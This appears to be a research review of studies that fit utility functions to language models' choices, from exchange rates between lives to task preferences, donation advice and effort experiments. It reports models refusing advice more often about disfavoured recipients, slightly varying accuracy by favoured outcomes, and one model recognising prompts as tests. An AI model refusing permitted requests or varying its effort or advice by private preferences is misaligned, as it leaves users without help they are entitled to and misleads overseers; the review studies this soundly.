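A large exchange rate could also come from an AI that values all lives almost equally. Suppose an AI always saves the larger number of people and uses nationality only to break ties. A researcher asks it to choose between options that each save 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people in one of 11 countries. The AI ranks every option that saves 1,000 people above every option that saves 100, and ranks the countries in the same order for each number of people.

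If its answers are unanimous, they reveal only this ranking. Suppose the fitting procedure spaces the utilities evenly. Multiplying the number of lives by ten then moves an option up 11 places, and switching from the AI's least favoured country to its most favoured moves it up ten. The fitted exchange rate between those two countries is therefore 10 to the power 10/11, or about 8 to 1, even though the AI would save 11 people from its least favoured country over ten from its most favoured.

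This case is invented, and not all of GPT-4o's answers were unanimous. The remedy is to offer numbers that are closer together and look for the point where the AI switches.

Mazeika and colleagues used a method of this kind to study patience. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model would choose half the time. This gives an exchange rate between present and future money without assuming how utility grows with money. GPT-4o's rates followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Curves of this kind also describe many people's choices.

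A researcher could do the same with lives by offering the AI one person in Japan against a gradually increasing number in the United States. If the AI never switched, however large the number, the researcher would learn that no finite exchange rate existed, whereas a fitted logarithmic curve with a positive slope always produces a finite rate.

### What the AI takes the question to mean

The prompt presents the options as observations, and GPT-4o picks the one that implies a better state of the world. It is not deciding who will die, as the claim that it would "trade" lives suggests. If 1,000 people escaped a flood in some country, they are safe, but there was also a flood there. An AI could therefore prefer to hear about a rescue in one country over another without valuing the people differently.

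Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their prompts don't specify the state of the world before the observation, so each model can assume a different one. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to the observation that it has been cured. They report that this caused little distortion in practice, but suggest specifying the starting state in future work.

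The prompt also leaves unclear whether the two options exclude each other. If the AI picks the rescue in Japan, it may assume that the Americans die, or that its choice doesn't affect them. A clearer prompt would state what happens to both groups under each option. If the exchange rates then moved close to 1, the original rates would mostly reflect how the AI had interpreted the question.

### Always choosing "A"

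Forced choices also make an AI answer when it has no preference. To study weak or absent preferences, Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs in which each outcome got less than 70% of the answers. On these pairs, GPT-4o often favoured the letter "A" whichever outcome it stood for, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference. As explained earlier, a bias towards one letter could produce the same answers, and the better fit from combining both orders doesn't rule out such a bias.

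GPT-4o's choices between money and a car suggest a way to test the two explanations. It answered "A" in both orders when the amount was $3,000. Suppose it did the same at $4,000. If both answers expressed true indifference, the car would be worth exactly $3,000 and exactly $4,000 to GPT-4o, so it should not care which amount it received. But it would presumably choose $4,000 every time. GPT-4o would then be answering "A" in both orders across a range of small preferences, either because of a letter bias or because it can't distinguish values that are close together.

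The Thurstonian model can fit such answers by giving the car's utility a large variance. A researcher might then conclude that the AI was unsure what a car is worth, when its answers actually depended on the letter labelling each option.

### Personas and other prompts

The high correlations between utilities from different wordings, mentioned earlier, are good evidence that GPT-4o's overall ordering is stable. When Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions at ten points in long software engineering tasks, the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes hardly changed, so unrelated technical text doesn't seem to affect them.

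Exchange rates could still vary a great deal. Suppose the utilities of all the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the utilities from two wordings have a correlation of 0.96. A typical outcome's utility under one wording then differs by about 0.28 from the value predicted from the other. This is small compared with the difference in utility between a kayak and an asteroid strike. But with a slope of 0.2, it corresponds to a fourfold change in the number of lives. The robustness checks compare utilities, so they don't show how stable the exchange rates are.

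Asking a model to play a particular person changes its utilities much more. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The fitted utilities therefore describe a model in a particular role, such as the default assistant.

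Further training can change them as well. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six Americans for each question, with profiles drawn from census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the assembly's answers. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training and held-out questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so much of the improvement could come from learning where the assembly ranked each outcome.

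### Evidence from newer models

In December 2025, *How AI Systems Think About Education* applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released the month before. The fitted utilities predicted which scenario the model chose more often in 92.79% of pairs, and 99.78% of sampled triples contained no cycle. Both figures are at least as good as GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o chose between quite different options.

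The scenarios probably made coherence easier to achieve. They came from 48 teaching principles, each with one version that followed the principle, one neutral version and one that contradicted it. A hypothetical AI might always prefer the first kind to the second and the second to the third, and choose at random between two scenarios of the same kind. Utilities would correctly predict its choices in all pairs of different kinds, which make up about 67% of the total, and in about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 84%. Cycles could occur only among three scenarios of the same kind, so about 97.3% of triples would contain none.

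GPT-5.1 did better than this imaginary AI, particularly on cycles, where its rate was 0.22% instead of 2.7%. So it seems to have a fairly consistent ordering within each kind of scenario too. But its accuracy of 92.79% is much less impressive compared with the imaginary AI's 84% than with the 50% expected from random answers.

GPT-5.1's preferences largely matched those of a panel of education experts where the experts agreed, and it still took consistent positions where they disagreed. For example, it prioritised emotional responsiveness, although only one of 17 experts preferred an AI that directly provides emotional support over one that recognises stress and refers the learner to a person. Its coherent utilities therefore can't all come from copying an expert consensus.

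Chawla and colleagues found cycles in models' preferences, and some models in Buchanan and Foster's experiments were imperfectly transitive. These results give less support to the idea that language models have one consistent ordering. Coherence has been found in at least one newer model too, but it seems to depend on the model and the options.

None of these three studies tests the exchange rates. The scenarios given to GPT-5.1 describe ways of teaching and don't come in quantities, so there is no slope to estimate. GPT-5.1 could be as coherent as GPT-4o and still value lives in every country equally.

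## Whether estimated utilities predict other answers and behaviour

Utilities that fit a model's forced choices very well might only summarise how it answers one kind of questionnaire. Getting the same utilities from a different response format, or using them to correctly predict choices left out of the fit, would be evidence that they describe more than that. The best evidence would be that they predict what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

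Behaviour is the most important test, because estimated utilities can predict an AI's other answers without reflecting what it prefers. For example, an AI that always picked the option whose description comes first in the alphabet would give the same answers in any format, and its estimated utilities would predict its choice in every left-out pair. But it would have no reason to work harder for an outcome whose description starts with A.

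### Choosing tasks in two formats

In a small experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said which of two tasks they would rather do. Ten of the twelve tasks were the five that Claude Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least in Anthropic's earlier tests, ranging from designing a deep-sea creature to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free text, which another model read to find the choice, or in a structured form that forced them to name an option. The experimenter fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each combination of model and format, with the utility of doing nothing set to zero.

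Each task's utility had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but its size sometimes differed substantially. For some tasks, the confidence intervals from the two formats did not overlap.

The agreement on signs is weak evidence of stable preferences, because the five least-liked tasks are all dangerous or hateful requests of the kind that developers train models to refuse. The disagreement on sizes may be less serious than it looks, because the structured form may only have made the random errors smaller. If so, plotting one format's utilities against the other's would show that they differ by a single factor. Both models often declined to choose between two disliked tasks in free text, so the free-text estimates for those tasks rest on fewer and possibly unrepresentative answers.

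The models also chose between sequences of two tasks, but only in the structured form. If utilities add up, a sequence's utility should equal the sum of its tasks' separate utilities. The two were correlated, but far from perfectly. For GPT-5 mini, a linear fit predicted utilities that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for more neutral sequences. This is roughly what would happen if GPT-5 mini disliked a sequence with one harmful task almost as much as a sequence with two.

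Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If utilities are additive, two tasks that are each better than doing nothing should also be better than doing nothing when combined. "Do nothing" therefore did not work as a fixed zero point, perhaps because the model disliked longer jobs.

A model's preference order seems to change less with the question format than the sizes of its estimated utilities do. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five unnamed frontier models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models chose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately ranked 36 of them. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. As a check, the models also ranked the recipients alphabetically, which they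 did almost perfectly, and that order had no correlation with their preferences.

### Asking for a price

Researchers can also ask for an amount of money, which should give the sizes directly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such amounts agree with each other. They described a traveller's or tenant's tastes to six models and asked two kinds of question. In one, the model estimated the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, it saw two offers with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

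Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $200 for a plain room and $300 for a better one, and the hotel charges $180 and $250. The plain room would leave the person $20 better off and the better room $50 better off, so the better room's price would have to rise by $30 to make them indifferent between the two. If the model answers $60 when asked directly for this increase, no single set of dollar values can account for all its answers.

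Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, so that random variation would mostly average out. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each description of a person's tastes, and let every item have its own value. For five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups within sampling error. The typical misfit was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

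Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest misfit for hotels but failed in only four groups, probably because its answers varied so much that 15 repetitions were too few to distinguish inconsistency from noise.

Changing the kind of question caused most of the disagreements. The directly stated price change differed significantly from the one implied by the two maximum prices in 42% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the model, when chance alone would produce about 5%. In 2% to 12% of comparisons, the two methods clearly implied preferences for different offers. The disagreements were generally smaller when Ford and colleagues kept the same kind of question but compared the two offers through an intermediate one.

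These questions are about another person's tastes, so the failures don't show that the models' own preferences are unstable. The test also assumes that the value of a dollar doesn't depend on how much the person has already spent. Ford and colleagues didn't test choices between two options, so their results don't contradict the hotel estimates from forced choices. But a researcher can't assume that asking for dollar amounts will give the same utilities as a fitted logit.

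### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

*Task Preferences* is an online digest of a section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. It reports that Anthropic measured the model's task preferences with pairwise choices over 3,600 synthetic tasks. For this model and the others Anthropic compared, the best predictors of a task's popularity were ratings of how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was.

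Claude Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model in the comparison. It was also the first to show a significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that it favoured complex tasks with room for autonomous exploration. But difficult tasks often require more autonomy, so a model that cared only about difficulty could also appear to like agency. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown a weak preference for easier tasks. (The card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 also has a section on task preferences, as the commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2* notes.)

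The correlations with helpfulness and harmlessness are to be expected, whether or not Claude Mythos Preview wants anything, because Anthropic trained it to be helpful and harmless. The preference for difficulty is more interesting because it can be tested. If it is more than a way of answering questions, the model should also choose harder work when it has to do the work, or give up on it less readily.

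### Donation advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues tested whether preferences predict behaviour by asking the same five models for advice in separate sessions. When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the order implied by the models' advice had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the order from their stated preferences. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

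The prediction is strong, and it could affect where money goes. But the questions are very similar. A model that judged one charity more effective than another would name it both as the one it preferred and as the one to support, even if it had no fondness for that charity. According to the institute's summary, Slama and colleagues used simulated users whose priorities agreed or conflicted with the model's preferences. The conflicts are more informative, because an adviser with no preferences of its own should then follow the user.

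The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences. Slama and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a usable answer. The more a model preferred a recipient, the fewer attempts this tended to take, with a rank correlation between 0.57 and 0.83.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with how much they liked the recipient. Three of the models called donating a personal decision in 96% to 99% of their refusals about the best-liked quarter of recipients, compared with 51% to 61% for the least-liked quarter. Controversy could explain much of this, because a model that avoids controversial causes would choose them less often and refuse to discuss them more often.

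### Whether favoured outcomes raise effort

Working harder for a preferred outcome would be better evidence, since the work is unrelated to the outcome. Slama and colleagues had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages from a test called BoolQ. They told the models in the prompt that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient.

Two models were more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The effects were also tiny. For the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A rank correlation can be high despite such a small rise because it measures how consistently accuracy rises, not how much.

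The models did no better for favoured recipients on two harder tests, web research and hacking challenges. But a difference as small as the one on BoolQ would have been undetectable on these tests. On the research test, each model made 1,325 attempts for its five most favoured recipients and another 1,325 for its five least favoured. Even if the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference in success rates could be almost two percentage points.

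Another drawback of tests with right and wrong answers is that a model may already be doing its best on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore used writing tasks. A forceful plea for effort had not changed scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but it did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.

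They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies or numbers of people or animals saved, such as 60 giant pandas. The utilities predicted an average of 94% of choices on pairs left out of the fit. A preference for larger numbers could explain some of that accuracy, but it was still 92% for policies, where there were no quantities to compare.

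The models then wrote for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if their piece won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which version was better. Zhou and Ackerman compared 8,400 such pairs, and ran other comparisons to check that writing quality could change at all.

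| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The models did not write better essays for outcomes they ranked highly. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but even its upper end is only about an eighth of the plea's effect in log-odds. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

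The models weren't already writing their best essays for every outcome, because they wrote better ones when given the plea. They also wrote no better for their favourite outcomes than in a version of the competition with no outcome. These findings make it harder to reconcile the result with real preferences by assuming that effort has no downside for an AI. Under that assumption, an AI should write its best essay for any outcome it likes at all, which may include saving even its least favourite animals.

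A more serious possibility is that the models did not believe the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman can point out that harmful outcomes, such as funding for ethnically targeted bioweapons, made the writing worse when they appeared in the same kind of prompt. This shows that the models took the outcome into account, but not that they thought it was real, because their training against harmful requests could have made them respond to the words alone.

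Across all the comparisons, a larger utility gap did not lead to a higher win rate. At the largest gaps, however, the higher-ranked outcome had a clear advantage, which suggests a link between utility and effort. This advantage came entirely from policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they strongly disfavoured, and no better than usual for those they favoured.

Games give another test, because a player's result depends on what the others do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from standard questionnaires with those inferred from play, and finds that the questionnaires do not consistently account for how the language models play. Its behavioural model allows for play that does not maximise utility, so mistakes in strategy need not count as a change in preferences.

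### Preferences, roles and expected answers

Mazeika and colleagues argue that coherent utilities amount to value systems. Part of their evidence is that the utilities are stable across wordings and predict open-ended choices, though both tests still involve asking the model what it would choose. The donation advice and the refusals add some support, since models produced them without being told to act on preferences.

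Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such utilities are not desires, and that a seemingly bad preference is therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They also doubt that these preferences come with feelings. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that seven models below the frontier did not write better when the outcome at stake was one they ranked highly. They did not run the experiment with people, so we don't know how large the effect would be for writers whose preferences nobody doubts. A biased preference could still do harm by affecting a model's advice, even if it never made the model try harder.

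Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for finding strong effects on advice but weak effects on performance. Training may push models to be helpful whoever benefits, which would hide real preferences in most tasks and reveal them only where being helpful gives less guidance. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from the training data, which could be consistent but affect behaviour only weakly. They think the second explanation probably applies to their own results.

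An AI could produce a coherent ranking without having preferences of its own. It may be playing a role, such as the agreeable assistant its developers trained it to be. It may be following the instruction to pick something, and ranking the options by whatever standard the prompt suggests. Or it may be guessing which answer the questioner expects. In one free-text reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose between two harmful tasks and described them as requests designed to test it.

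A good logit fit doesn't show why an AI chooses as it does. Suppose three AIs each choose to write a poem over a business report 73% of the time. The first wants to write the poem. The second is playing a creative assistant who would want to write it. The third has learned that 73% of people asked this question pick the poem, and answers in the same proportion. The fitted utility gap is about 1 for all three. If people's choices from other menus also follow a logit, the third AI's choices will satisfy IIA, and its fitted utilities will predict held-out choices as well as the first AI's do. Collecting more answers would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't help tell the three AIs apart.

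The fitted utilities may not describe a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues warn that pooling conversations can make a preference look stable when the ordering differs from one conversation to another. Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably resolve this either, since Yamin and colleagues found that the costs models reported matched their diagnoses less well than the inferred costs did.

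### Tests that would separate these readings

In a useful test, an AI with its own preferences should behave differently from one that is playing a part or guessing.

| Test | Result that favours a preference | Result that favours another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Give the AI a range of roles | Part of its ranking survives in all of them | The whole ranking changes with the role |
| Hint that the questioner hopes for the opposite answer | Its choices stay the same | Its choices follow the hint |
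| Have it predict what most people would answer, and find pairs where its own choice differs | Its own choices predict what it does later | Its predictions about people do so better |
| Make it do the task it picks, or give something up to get it | It picks the same tasks and accepts a cost for them | Its choices change once they have consequences |
| Alter the internal activity that predicts its utilities | Its choices and its unprompted behaviour both shift | Only its answers to the questionnaire shift |

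None of these tests is decisive alone. An AI with real preferences might still give in to a hint out of politeness, and a penalty described in a prompt is only as convincing as the rest of the prompt. The last test comes closest to showing causation, and Slama and colleagues suggest a version of it because their results are only correlational.

Role-play would be the hardest explanation to rule out. If an AI played the same role in every conversation, made sacrifices for it and could not be persuaded to drop it, it would behave like an AI that had the role's preferences. The difference would then hardly matter for predicting what the AI will do. It could still matter for whether the AI has interests that someone ought to respect, because that depends on more than its choices.
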